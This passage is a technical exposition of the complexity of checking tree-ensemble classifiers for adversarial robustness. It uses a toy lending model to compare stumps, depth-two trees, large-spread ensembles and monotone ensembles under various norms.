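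The advice also depends on what stays fixed when the number of trees falls. A full tree of depth D has 2ᴰ leaves, so K such trees have a bound of 2ᴰᴷ. Twelve trees of depth 5 and five trees of depth 12 both give 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, so exchanging trees for depth at that rate doesn't lower the bound. The gain in the table comes from keeping the total number of leaves constant, so that depth grows slowly as the number of trees falls. The depth of a balanced tree rises from 6 to about 11 when the number of trees drops from 100 to three.

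A lender also usually can't convert its existing model into one with few trees. An equivalent model with fewer trees may be exponentially larger, like the single tree with more than 10¹⁵ leaves that replaces a forest of 99 small ones. The lender would have to train a different model with few trees, which might be less accurate. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* is a theoretical paper and doesn't measure this loss of accuracy.

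Even three trees can have too many combinations of leaves to search if their size is not limited. Three trees trained on 10,000 rows until every row has its own leaf could have 10¹² combinations. Capping each tree at 1,000 leaves lowers that to 10⁹, which an ordinary computer can search.

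## Shallow trees and the choice of norm

Limiting the depth of the trees helps much less than limiting their number. For a sum-ensemble of stumps, which have one split each, r* is quick to compute in L∞ and L0 but NP-hard in L1 and L2. With trees of depth two, computing r* is NP-hard in all four norms.

### Stumps under L∞

Each stump tests one feature, so the score of a stump ensemble is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Under L∞, the attacker's limits are also separate for each feature. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses these two facts to check a sum-ensemble of T stumps exactly in O(T log T) time.

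Suppose the lender replaces its model with five stumps and a constant of −5.5, and approves when the total is above zero:

- Income above 38 adds 2, income above 41 subtracts 3, and income above 45 adds 5.
- Debt of 10 or less adds 3, and debt of 7 or less adds 1.

The applicant with income 36 and debt 13 scores −5.5. The exact check for a radius ε has three steps:

1. Group the stumps by feature.
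2. For each feature, sort the thresholds within ε of the applicant's value. Go through them from the lowest permitted value to the highest, updating the score at each one, and record the best score for the attacker.
3. Add up the best scores and the constant. The row is robust if the total is not above zero.

At a radius of 5.5, income can contribute −1, 0 or +2, with +2 for an income between 38 and 41. Debt can contribute at most +3. The highest possible total is −0.5, so the row is robust. Sorting accounts for the log T in the running time, since the other steps handle each threshold once.

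The fast check, applied to each stump separately, can give a wrong answer only when stumps on the same feature conflict. At a radius of 10, it would add 2 + 5 = 7 points for income, but any income above 45 also loses 3 points, so the true maximum is 4.

To find r*, Andriushchenko and Hein list the distance from the row to every threshold and run the check at each distance in increasing order, until the prediction flips. (An upward move needs slightly more than the radius shown.)

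| Radius | Threshold that comes within reach | Best from income | Best from debt | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | −5.5 |
| 2 | income 38 | +2 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 3 | debt 10 | +2 | +3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | income 41 | +2 | +3 | −0.5 |
| 6 | debt 7 | +2 | +4 | +0.5 |

So r* is 6. The evasion cuts debt to 7 but raises income only to just over 38, because raising it past 41 would lose 3 points.

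There are at most T + 1 radii, so trying them all takes O(T² log T). The best total never falls as the radius grows, so a binary search needs only about log T checks. A single pass over the sorted distances is faster still. Each new threshold affects one feature, so it is enough to store, for each feature, its score at the lowest and highest values reached so far and its best score in between. After sorting, each threshold takes constant time, so computing r* takes O(T log T), including the sort.

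(The published listing has a small slip. In Andriushchenko and Hein's stumps, a value equal to the threshold goes right, so a downward move has to go slightly past it. The listing subtracts this tiny extra distance from the radius instead of adding it.)

The check is fast enough to use during training. Andriushchenko and Hein choose each new stump to minimise the worst-case loss within the radius, and they tested the method on eight datasets with features scaled to between 0 and 1. On the breast-cancer data, ordinary boosted stumps misclassified 2.9% of test rows, but an attacker with an L∞ radius of 0.3 could raise this to 98.5%. The robustly trained stumps misclassified 5.1% without an attack and 10.9% with one.

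The fast check was also close to exact in these experiments. For ordinary stumps on the diabetes data, it gave an upper bound of 56.5% on the error under attack, while the true error was 54.5%. For the stumps trained on the exact worst-case loss, the bound exceeded the true error by at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Stumps under L0

For an attacker who can change k features, Wang and colleagues compute the most that each feature could move the score, sort the features by this amount, and add up the k largest amounts. In the loan model, moving income above 45 adds 4 points to the score, and moving debt to 7 or less also adds 4. Neither change alone can overcome the score of −5.5, but both together can, so r* is 2. The running time per row is O(T + d log d) for d features if each feature's thresholds are already sorted.

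For stumps, the same sorted list also gives the smallest sufficient set of features, which is NP-hard to find for a single tree. One can fix features in order, starting with the largest possible gain, until the remaining features together can't flip the prediction. In the loan model, fixing either income or debt is enough.

Wang and colleagues ran the L0 check on five models of 20 stumps each, which they had trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method to resist L∞ attacks. They counted the test rows that a model either misclassified already or would misclassify after a change to one feature:

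| Dataset | Error when one feature can change |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.62% |
| Diabetes | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two kinds of shoe | 16.35% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 5 | 4.50% |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 26.43% |

The check is exact, so these are real evasions, not artefacts of a loose bound. The two tabular models did far worse than the three image models, probably because each column contributes a large share of the score when a table has few columns, whereas an image spreads the score over many pixels. Training against small errors in every column therefore gave almost no protection against one forged column.

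### Stumps under L1 and L2

Under the L1 norm, changes to all the features count toward one budget, and some changes use more of it than others. The attacker has to choose which features to change, as in the knapsack problem, where the chosen items must have a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D.

The reduction from knapsack to evasion gives each item its own feature and stump. For an item of weight w and value v, the feature starts at w, and the stump lowers the score by v when the feature is 0 or less. The smallest L1 change that triggers the stump is therefore exactly w. The score starts at D − ½, the radius is C, and the prediction flips when the score is negative.

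For example, suppose three items have weights 6, 5 and 5 and values 7, 5 and 5, with C = D = 10. The row is then (6, 5, 5), and its score is 9.5.

| Features lowered to 0 | L1 distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 9.5 |
| 2 or 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 1, with 2 or 3 | 11 | −2.5 |
| all three | 16 | −7.5 |

Starting with the feature that lowers the score most per unit of distance can fail to flip the prediction even when another choice would succeed. Here, feature 1 lowers the score by 7/6 points per unit, against 1 for the others. But changing it leaves only 4 units of the budget, too few to change another stump's output, so the score stops at 2.5. Lowering features 2 and 3 instead uses the whole budget and flips the prediction.

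In general, moving a feature only part of the way to its threshold wastes distance, so each of the attacker's options corresponds to a subset of items. An evasion within the radius exists exactly when some subset weighs at most C and is worth at least D. For L2, the distances to the thresholds are the square roots of the weights, and the radius is √C. Wang and colleagues used this reduction to prove that the evasion question for stumps is NP-complete for every Lp distance with p strictly between 0 and infinity.

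A shared budget makes the problem hard only when changes to different features use different amounts of it. For the row (6, 5, 5), r* is 5 in L∞, 2 in L0, 10 in L1 and about 7.07 in L2. L∞ has no shared budget, so a radius of 5 is enough to lower both features 2 and 3. L0 has a shared budget, but every change uses 1 unit of it, so the attacker takes the largest drops first. If L0 gives each feature its own weight, the amounts differ again, and the same reduction shows that the problem is NP-hard for stumps in that distance too.

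### Boundary cases in the published proof

Wang and colleagues' version of the reduction fails when a subset meets either limit exactly. Their stumps lower the score only when a feature is strictly past its threshold, the score starts at D, and an evasion needs a score strictly below zero. In the example, items 2 and 3 together weigh exactly 10 and are worth exactly 10, so the knapsack problem has a solution. But there is no evasion, because moving both features past their thresholds takes slightly more than 10 and lowers the score only to exactly 0.

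Both errors are easy to fix. The stump should act when the feature reaches its threshold, which agrees with the paper's earlier general definition of a stump. Starting at D − ½ fixes the other error, because the values are whole numbers and so the score can never be zero.

For L2, the reduction has to round, because √5 and most other square roots can't be written down exactly. It can round each threshold distance down and the radius up. If the rounding changes the sum of the squared distances and the square of the radius by less than ½ each, no subset of weight C + 1 or more is within the rounded radius, so the theorem still holds.

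### Rounding the budget

Knapsack is hard only when the numbers are long. If the weights are short whole numbers, a table of the best drop for each budget solves it quickly. The table for the example, with some of the budgets left out, is:

| Features considered | Budget 4 | Budget 5 | Budget 6 | Budget 9 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
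| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

To fill each entry, the method compares the ways to treat the newest feature. With a budget of 10, the attacker can leave feature 3 alone and get a drop of 7, or use 5 on it and the remaining 5 on the earlier features, for a drop of 5 + 5 = 10. The work is proportional to the number of features times the budget. This is exponential in the number of digits of the budget, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness proof.

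Real thresholds can have many decimals, so Wang and colleagues allow only budgets that are multiples of a step size ν. Let C(δ, j) be the lowest score that feature j can contribute when it moves by less than δ, and let P be the smallest number of steps whose total length is more than ε. Their table holds a value D(aν, j) for each budget of a steps and the first j features, computed by the rule

D(aν, j + 1) = min over b from 1 to a of [ D((a − b + 1)ν, j) + C(bν, j + 1) ].

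The two shares, b and a − b + 1, add up to one step more than the budget. The extra step makes the method sound because it allows for rounding. If an attacker uses 2.5 steps on one feature and 7.5 on the rest, rounding both up gives 3 + 8 = 11 steps for a budget of 10. The table therefore covers every real attack, and the final score is never higher than the true minimum. If that score is positive, the row is robust.

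The method is incomplete because the extra steps also admit attacks that exceed the radius. For example, the row (6, 5, 5) is robust at an L1 radius of 9 because r* is 10. With ν = 2, P is 5, and the two extra steps bring the total to 7. Features 2 and 3 need 3 steps each and feature 1 gets the minimum share of 1, so the table includes the attack of L1 size 10. The lowest score in the table is −0.5, and the check outputs "unknown". For this row, the check can certify only radii below 8 with ν = 2, but it certifies every radius below 10 with ν = 1.

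Rounding adds an error of at most one step, ν, per feature, so an answer of "unknown" means that a real evasion exists within ε + dν. Setting ν to ε/(100d) limits the error to 1% of the radius. For 50 features this takes about 5,000 steps, and a search over radii then gives a certified lower bound within about 1% of r*. For L2, the table runs over squared distances and gives a similar guarantee. For stumps, r* is therefore NP-hard to compute exactly in L1 and L2, but it can be approximated as closely as one likes in polynomial time. For deeper ensembles, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of r* within even a factor of a million, unless P = NP.

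(Wang and colleagues give the running time as O(Pd + T). Their rule as written compares up to P shares for each of P budgets, so a direct implementation takes about P²d steps, which is still polynomial.)

On the same five models, Wang and colleagues compared the rounded table with an exact mixed-integer programming solver, which can take exponential time. At L1 radii between 0.05 and 0.3, the two methods gave the same error on both tabular datasets and errors within 0.1 percentage points of each other on the image datasets. The table took at most 1.3 milliseconds per row, while the exact solver took between 17 and 110 milliseconds. An ensemble of 20 stumps is evidently too small for the solver's exponential worst case to matter.

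The radius had a much larger effect than the rounding. On the breast-cancer data, the L∞-trained stumps had an error of 10.94% at an L1 radius of 0.3 and 99.27% at a radius of 1. When features run from 0 to 1, an L1 radius of 1 lets the attacker set any one feature to any value in that range.

### Votes of stumps

The knapsack reduction needs leaf scores of many different sizes, which a voting ensemble doesn't have. With T stumps that each cast one vote, the attacker can gain at most T votes. A table can therefore record the smallest L1 distance, or squared L2 distance, needed to gain each number of votes from the first j features. The table has at most T + 1 columns, and filling it takes about T² steps.

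This adaptation of the standard knapsack method gives r* exactly, so the evasion question for a majority vote of stumps is in P for all four norms. The same table works for a sum-ensemble whose leaf scores are small whole numbers. Gradient boosting usually produces scores with many digits, and rounding them to make the table small would change the model slightly.

### Depth two

A tree of depth two can make the effect of one feature depend on another, which a sum of stumps can't do. This is enough to make the evasion question NP-complete under L∞. The following derivation starts from MAX-2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes at least t clauses true in a given list of two-literal clauses. This problem is NP-complete, even though deciding whether all the clauses can be true together takes only polynomial time.

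As in the proof from 3-SAT, each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. For "a or b" the tree is:

- If a > 0.5, 1; otherwise, if b > 0.5, 1; otherwise 0.

The ensemble accepts a row when the total is above t − ½. Take five clauses and t = 4:

| Clause | Score of (1, 1, 0) | Score of (0, 1, 0) |
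|---|---|---|
| a or b | 1 | 1 |
| not a or c | 0 | 1 |
| not b or c | 0 | 0 |
| not a or not c | 1 | 1 |
| not b or not c | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

The model rejects (1, 1, 0) and accepts (0, 1, 0), so r* is 0.5 in L∞. If t were 5, the model would accept no row, because the first clause requires a or b to be true, and whichever is true requires both c and not c.

For a general list of clauses, any row of 0s and 1s can be the starting point. If it already makes at least t clauses true, the answer to the MAX-2-SAT question is yes. Otherwise, with the same radii as in the 3-SAT proof, an evasion exists exactly when some assignment makes at least t clauses true.

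Approximation is hard at this depth too, because an extra stump with a distant threshold works here as it did in the 3-SAT construction.

With two literals per clause, the large penalties used in the 3-SAT proof would encode only whether all the clauses can be true at once, which is easy to decide. The hardness at depth two comes from finding how many clauses can be true at once, which needs only scores of 0 and 1. Restricting the scores to short numbers therefore doesn't make the problem easier at depth two, although it does for stumps.

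It also carries over to majority votes. If there are m clauses and t is more than m/2, adding 2t − m − 1 trees that always vote no makes t votes the smallest majority. The example needs two extra trees, which makes the majority four votes out of seven. Smaller values of t don't matter, because a random assignment makes three quarters of the clauses true on average, provided that each clause has two different variables.

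Wang and colleagues credit Kantchelian and colleagues with showing NP-completeness for multiple trees of depth two or more. The 3-SAT proof uses trees of depth three, so depth two needs a separate argument such as this one. The clique reduction of Ordyniak and colleagues is another. They state their result for trees of constant size, but the largest trees they need test two features each, so they have depth two.

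Ensembles of clause trees are hard because each tree combines two features, not because of depth alone. If every tree tests only one feature, however many times, the total score is still a sum of one function per feature, and the stump algorithms work unchanged.

### Trees of constant size

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* extends the constant-size result from majority votes to weighted votes and proves similar results for ensembles of small linear models and small neural networks. The paper concludes that the difficulty comes from combining the models, not from their size, so it remains even when the trees have constant size.

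Stumps are an exception to this conclusion. On the yes/no features that the paper uses for its L0 results, a weighted vote of stumps is a linear model, and the paper lists the smallest L0 evasion of a linear model as solvable in polynomial time. Finding the smallest L0 evasion is therefore easy for ensembles of three-node trees, although it is NP-hard for ensembles of five-node trees. A lender that reduces its trees from depth six to stumps gains a worst-case guarantee, which it would not gain by stopping at depth two. However, a vote of stumps cannot represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low.

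The table shows the time needed to compute r* exactly for a tree with n nodes or an ensemble of T stumps, when the features can change independently. It leaves out the one-off sorting of the thresholds on each feature.

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | O(n) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Voting ensemble of stumps | O(T log T) | O(T log T) | about T² steps |
| Sum-ensemble of stumps | O(T log T) | O(T log T) | NP-hard, but easy to approximate |
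| Ensemble of trees of depth two or more | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

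## Ensembles restricted so that checking is fast

Cutting every tree down to a stump makes L∞ and L0 checks fast but stops the model from using two features together. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Stefano Calzavara and colleagues keep the deep trees and restrict where their thresholds can lie. They use the term verifiable learning for the general idea of training only models that are easy to check, instead of building a better checker for whatever training produces.

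### Keeping thresholds apart

Let k be the attacker's budget, the radius of the evasion question. An ensemble is large-spread for k if, on every feature, any two thresholds from different trees are more than 2k apart. Thresholds in the same tree can be any distance apart.

With a budget of k in L1, L2 or L∞, an attacker can move a feature from v to anywhere between v − k and v + k. That range is 2k wide, so it never contains thresholds from two different trees. For any row, each feature can therefore change the path through at most one tree.

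Take an applicant with an income of 41 and a debt of 13, a budget of 2, and two trees that both deny:

- Tree F: if income ≤ 40, approve; otherwise deny.
- Tree G: if income ≤ 42, deny; otherwise approve.

Lowering income by 1 flips Tree F, and raising it by a little over 1 flips Tree G. No income flips both trees, and adding the two changes returns the applicant's income to almost exactly 41. The thresholds are only 2 apart, but a budget of 2 requires a gap of more than 4.

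Now replace Tree G with another tree:

- Tree H: if income > 45, approve; otherwise, if debt ≤ 12, approve; otherwise deny.

Trees F and H both test income, but their thresholds are 5 apart. This applicant can flip F only through income and H only through debt, so the two attacks can be combined. An income of 40 with a debt of 12 flips both trees. An applicant with an income of 44 could flip H by raising it past 45, but that income would be too far from 40 to flip F.

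Conversely, any change that flips several trees of a large-spread ensemble splits into separate changes, one per tree, with no feature in common. A joint attack is therefore at least as large as the smallest attacks on the individual trees combined.

An L0 attacker can move a feature any distance, so no gap is wide enough. The formal definition measures the gap in the same norm as the attack, and in L0 two numbers are never more than 1 apart. An ensemble is therefore large-spread for L0 only if no two trees share a feature.

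### Checking a majority vote

Let m be the number of trees, which is odd so that no vote can tie, and let N be the total number of nodes in all the trees. The algorithm in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* has three steps:

1. Walk through each tree to find the smallest change, within the budget, that makes it vote for the other class. A tree that already does so costs 0.
2. Count the trees that such a change can win over. If there are fewer than (m + 1)/2, the row is robust.
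3. Otherwise sort the costs and combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest. An evasion exists exactly when the result is at most k.

The attacks on different trees share no features, so the size of a combined attack is the sum of the individual sizes in L0 and L1, the largest of them in L∞, and the square root of the sum of their squares in L2. Suppose the smallest attacks on four of five trees have sizes 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the fifth tree is out of reach. Suppose also that each attack changes at most one feature, so its size is the same in L1, L2 and L∞. The attacker needs three votes, and the three smallest attacks combined have size 0.4 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 0.7 in L1. With a limit of 0.6, the row is robust in L1 but not in L2 or L∞.

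Walking through the trees takes O(N) time and sorting takes O(m log m), for a total of O(N + m log m). With 101 trees of depth six, N is at most 12,827 and m log m is about 670, so the walk takes nearly all the time. (A full sort isn't necessary. Standard selection algorithms find the smallest half of a list in linear time, which would lower the total to O(N).)

The check is exact only for radii below half the smallest gap between trees. At larger radii the spacing may not help at all. In the ensemble built from a 3-SAT formula, the thresholds for one variable can be arbitrarily far apart, provided the trees that need the variable to be false have the lower thresholds. A value between two thresholds then never satisfies more literals than one of the extreme values. Once the radius reaches all the thresholds, the problem is as hard as it is without the spacing.

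### Boosted ensembles

In a voting ensemble, the attacker always targets the trees that take the smallest changes to flip. In a sum-ensemble, a small change may barely move the score while a larger one moves it a lot. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (preprint 2024, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2025) therefore gives each reachable leaf two numbers: the size of the change needed to reach it, and its gain, which is how far it moves the total towards the other class. The attacker chooses at most one new leaf per tree to maximise the total gain within the budget.

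Under L∞ there is no shared budget, so the attacker picks the reachable leaf with the highest gain in each tree. Finding these leaves takes O(N) time. This fast check is exact here because the best leaves of different trees can't conflict.

Under L1 and L2 the problem stays NP-hard. The stumps in the knapsack reduction each test a feature of their own, so they already form a large-spread ensemble for every budget. (The preprint gives its own proof, from the problem of choosing whole numbers that add up to a target. The proof works for L1, but its version for L2 squares the numbers. With the numbers 3 and 4 and a target of 7, it requires a score of 49, although the two trees together give only 9 + 16 = 25.)

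*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* also solves the problem with the kind of knapsack table used for stumps, with a row for each tree and a column for each unit of budget. The difference is that a tree can offer several leaves, of which the attacker can choose at most one. Suppose the budget is 4 and three trees offer these leaves:

- Tree 1: cost 1 for a gain of 2, or cost 3 for a gain of 5.
- Tree 2: cost 2 for a gain of 4.
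- Tree 3: cost 1 for a gain of 1.

The best possible total gain is 7, which comes from choosing the weaker leaf of Tree 1 and keeping enough budget for both other trees. Choosing the stronger leaf leaves one unit of budget and gives a total gain of 6.

This algorithm is pseudo-polynomial: its running time grows with the budget's numeric value, not its number of digits. Costs with decimals must first be scaled up to whole numbers. With four decimal places and an L1 budget of 0.15, the table has about 1,500 columns. L2 uses squared distances, which have eight decimal places, so the same budget takes about 2.25 million columns. Rounding the costs down and the budget up saves time but, as with stumps, makes the check incomplete.

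The paper claims that the problem is also NP-hard for L0, but its algorithm contradicts this unless P = NP. An L0 budget never needs to exceed the number of columns in the data, so the algorithm's table has polynomial size. The preprint's proof represents a number s by s separate features, and writing them down takes time exponential in the number of digits of s.

### How training enforces the gaps

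An ordinary forest almost never satisfies the large-spread condition. Calzavara and colleagues first tried to select compatible trees from standard random forests, but on their datasets every pair of trees violated the condition because the trees reused the same important features, often with the same thresholds. They also proved that deciding whether a forest contains a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard.

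Their training algorithm therefore moves thresholds as well as selecting trees. It trains a forest two to six times larger than needed, picks a random tree from it, and then repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest features that conflict with the trees already chosen. When two thresholds are too close, it pushes them apart by a random amount. If conflicts remain after a maximum of 100 or 500 rounds of this, it discards the new tree. It can also divide the features into groups and train a separate set of trees on each, since trees from different groups can't conflict.

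For boosted ensembles the method is simpler. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a gradient boosting library, so that once a tree uses a threshold, later trees can't split the same feature within 2k of it. This restriction can use up the available splits and end training early.

The gaps also limit the number of trees when a table has few columns. On a column scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 requires gaps of more than 0.1, so at most ten trees can split on that column. With ten such columns and five columns per tree, the ensemble can have at most 20 trees. The gaps are less of a problem for yes/no columns because any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the two values, so training can spread the thresholds out without changing the prediction for any real row.

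### Accuracy and checking times

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* reports tests on two image tasks and two security tasks. The image tasks are telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST and 2s from 6s in MNIST, and the security tasks are detecting malware in REWEMA and spam pages in Webspam. The table compares voting ensembles of 101 trees with a maximum depth of six, at the largest L∞ budget tested on each dataset. "Under attack" means the share of test rows that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget.

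| Dataset | k | Ordinary, no attack | Large-spread, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Large-spread, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

(The ranges are there because the checker for ordinary forests ran out of time on some rows.)

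At the smallest budgets, the restriction did not lower accuracy on either image task, but it lowered it by 3 points on Webspam and 9 points on REWEMA. The REWEMA result shows that the restriction can cancel the benefit of a larger model. Moving from 25 trees of depth four to 101 trees of depth six raised the ordinary forest's accuracy from 88% to 98%, but the large-spread forest never got above 89%. In an analysis of feature importance, the ordinary forest relied on a few numerical columns, which the large-spread forest partly replaced with categorical and ordinal ones.

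Boosting removes most of this loss, probably because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, large-spread boosted models were as accurate as ordinary boosted models, to the nearest percentage point, at every L∞ budget tested on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and Webspam. With 101 trees on Webspam and k = 0.0006, the boosted version reached 97% accuracy and the voting version 85%. For L0 and L1 attackers, the loss was at most 3 percentage points. Robustness did not always improve. On Fashion-MNIST with an L1 budget of 0.15, 66% of rows were robust in the large-spread model and 72% in the ordinary one, which the paper attributes to the restricted model being smaller.

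Those three datasets have hundreds of columns each. The paper also covers two narrower tables from Twitter, with 15 columns for detecting spam accounts and 25 for spam links. It trains a separate model for each of three properties:

- changing one feature that is cheap to fake moves the score by at most a set amount;
- changing all the cheap features at once lowers the score by at most a set amount;
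- moving every feature by a small fraction of its standard deviation changes the score only slightly.

Each model satisfied its property on every test row and lost at most 2 points of accuracy. These properties limit how far the score can move, so they don't by themselves guarantee that the label stays the same.

Checking was fast throughout. The voting checker processed the MNIST test set, about 4,200 rows, in 129 seconds using 0.03 GB of memory. The boosted checker took between 1 and 13 seconds for 500 rows in every setting on the three wide datasets, and at most 12 seconds for all 63,401 spam links. An existing L∞ checker took up to 3,448 seconds for 500 rows on ordinary boosted models of the same size, although it was as fast or faster on MNIST. Training a large-spread vote can be slower than checking it. At the largest budgets, training with 101 trees took 13 seconds on REWEMA and 1,835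 seconds on Webspam.

### Monotone ensembles

Trees F and G clash because one rewards a lower income and the other a higher one. A lender could instead forbid trees like F. An ensemble is monotone if raising any feature, with the others fixed, never lowers the score. (If the score should fall as a feature rises, as with debt, one can reverse the sign of that feature.)

Under L∞, an attacker raises the score as much as possible by adding k to every feature, which gives one corner of the box of permitted rows. Running the ensemble once on that corner shows whether evasion is possible. To lower the score, the attacker uses the opposite corner.

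The lender's original three trees are monotone, since a higher income or a lower debt never turns an approval into a denial. For the applicant with income 36 and debt 13, the best corner at a radius of 3.5 is (39.5, 9.5), which the model denies, so the row is robust at that radius. At a radius of 5 the best corner is (41, 8), which the model approves, so the row is not robust. Both answers agree with the r* of 4 found earlier. Unlike the large-spread check, this method works at every L∞ radius, and it also allows a different limit for each feature.

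The 3-SAT construction is hard because some trees require a variable to be true and others require it to be false. Monotonicity removes this conflict, just as setting every variable to true satisfies every clause in a formula without negations.

It doesn't help in the other norms, as a short reduction from the clique problem shows. Give each point of a network a feature with the value 0, and give each link between two points a and b a tree:

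- If a ≤ 0.5, 0; otherwise, if b ≤ 0.5, 0; otherwise 1.

All these trees are monotone, and their outputs sum to the number of links between the chosen points. An attacker who can change c features reaches a sum of c(c − 1)/2 only by choosing c points that are all linked to one another. The L0 evasion question is therefore NP-hard for monotone ensembles of depth two. An L1 budget slightly above c/2, or an L2 budget slightly above √c/2, also allows exactly c changes, so the question is NP-hard under those norms too.

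The table compares the two restrictions.

| Ensemble | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-spread vote | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) |
| Large-spread sum | O(N) | about N × k steps | NP-hard, pseudo-polynomial |
| Monotone vote or sum | one evaluation | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Monotonicity is plausible when higher values in a column always count for a decision or always count against it, as with income or missed payments in lending. Lenders may want it anyway, because it is hard to justify denying a loan to someone who would have got it with a lower income. LightGBM and XGBoost, another boosting library, can enforce monotonicity on chosen columns during training. It is a poor fit for columns such as blood pressure, where both extremes are bad, and it has no meaning for categories without an order.

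A model that is monotone in only some columns is still easier to check under L∞. The checker moves those columns to their worst values and searches over the rest. If 48 of 50 columns are monotone, the search has only two dimensions, so an ensemble with 700 splits has at most about 120,000 cells to try.

### Changing the model to suit the checker

One could object that both restrictions replace the model one wanted with one that is easy to check. A guarantee for a large-spread forest doesn't apply to the ordinary forest the lender would otherwise have used.

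Calzavara and colleagues reply that easy checking is their main goal and that any extra robustness is a by-product. They argue that the accuracy remains acceptable because it is far higher than always predicting the more common class would give. They also point out that checking an ordinary model may reveal little about its robustness. For the boosted Webspam model at the largest L∞ budget, the existing checker could show only that between 61% and 97% of rows were robust.

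Doing better than always guessing the more common class is a low standard. The REWEMA data is split evenly between the classes, so the restricted forest's 88% accuracy is far above that standard, but its error rate is still six times that of the ordinary forest. A better measure is the share of rows attackers would have to target before the restricted forest makes fewer errors overall. If attackers choose rows at random and always find an evasion when one exists, the figures in the table above put that share at about 10% on Fashion-MNIST, 50% on REWEMA and 90% on Webspam. On MNIST, the restricted forest is at least as good at any rate of attack. For a malware filter that faces mostly ordinary files, the REWEMA forest would lose too much accuracy to be worth using if robustness were its only benefit.

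The complaint is weaker for the boosted models, which lost almost no accuracy under L∞. But their budgets were small, at most 0.03 on the image tasks and 0.0008 on Webspam, and larger budgets need wider gaps.

A restricted form also helps people check models that others trained. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) uses a similar restriction for classifiers that aren't trees. Its learning algorithm produces models of a limited form, and a verifier rejects any model without that form and tests the robustness of the rest. Under standard complexity assumptions, users can then leave the training to a service they don't trust.

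Tree ensembles allow the same arrangement. An auditor can confirm that an ensemble is large-spread in O(N log N) time by sorting the thresholds on each feature and comparing neighbours from different trees. The auditor can confirm that each tree is monotone by comparing its leaves in pairs. If some row in one leaf is at least as high on every feature as some row in another, the first leaf's score must be at least as high as the second's.

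## Questions about all inputs: sensitivity, glitches and counting

The evasion question covers only the rows near one applicant, so a lender that answers it for 10,000 past applicants still can't rule out a problem with the next one. To support a claim such as "nobody's loan depends on their marital status", the lender needs a check that covers every possible row, as a check that a tree is monotone does.

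When features are numerical, checking whether every input is robust isn't useful, because only a model that gives every input the same label would pass. Any other model changes its label at some threshold, and inputs on either side of that threshold can be arbitrarily close. A useful check of a whole model therefore limits which features may change, looks for a more unusual pattern than a single label change, or measures how common label changes are.

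### Sensitivity

A model is sensitive to a set of features F if there are two rows that agree on every feature outside F and get different labels. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) study how hard this is to check. They point out that other researchers use the same definition for fairness, with F containing protected features such as gender.

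If one of the two rows is given, this is an evasion question in which only the features in F can change, and it is quick to answer when F contains a single feature. Sensitivity is harder because the checker must also choose the values that the two rows share. If F contains every feature, the question is whether the model ever outputs both labels, which Kantchelian and colleagues had already shown to be NP-complete for sum-ensembles.

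For one tree, it is enough to compare leaves in pairs. Two leaves with different labels reveal sensitivity exactly when their boxes overlap on every feature outside F. Take this tree:

- If the applicant is married: if income ≤ 40, deny; otherwise approve.
- If not: if income ≤ 45, deny; otherwise approve.

The leaf that approves married applicants and the leaf that denies unmarried ones overlap on incomes from 40 to 45, so the tree is sensitive to marital status. For example, an applicant with an income of 43 gets the loan only if married. If both thresholds were 40, no approving leaf would overlap with a denying leaf, and the tree would not be sensitive to marital status even though it tests marital status first. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs of leaves, which a computer can compare almost instantly.

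We can merge a few trees into a product tree and compare its leaves in the same way. This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of trees, but the exponent is twice as large as for the evasion question.

### Why one protected feature is enough for hardness

Ahmad and colleagues prove that sensitivity is NP-complete for sum-ensembles even when F contains only one feature and the trees have depth three. They start from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and add a clause consisting of only a new variable v. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1/(m + 1) if the clause is true and −1 otherwise. The outputs sum to 1 if all the clauses are true and to at most −1/(m + 1) otherwise.

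The model rejects every row where v is false, because the extra clause is then false. When v is true, it accepts exactly the rows whose other variables satisfy the original formula. So the model is sensitive to v exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the four-clause formula used earlier, the assignment (1, 0, 0, 1) scores 1 with v true and −0.2 with v false.

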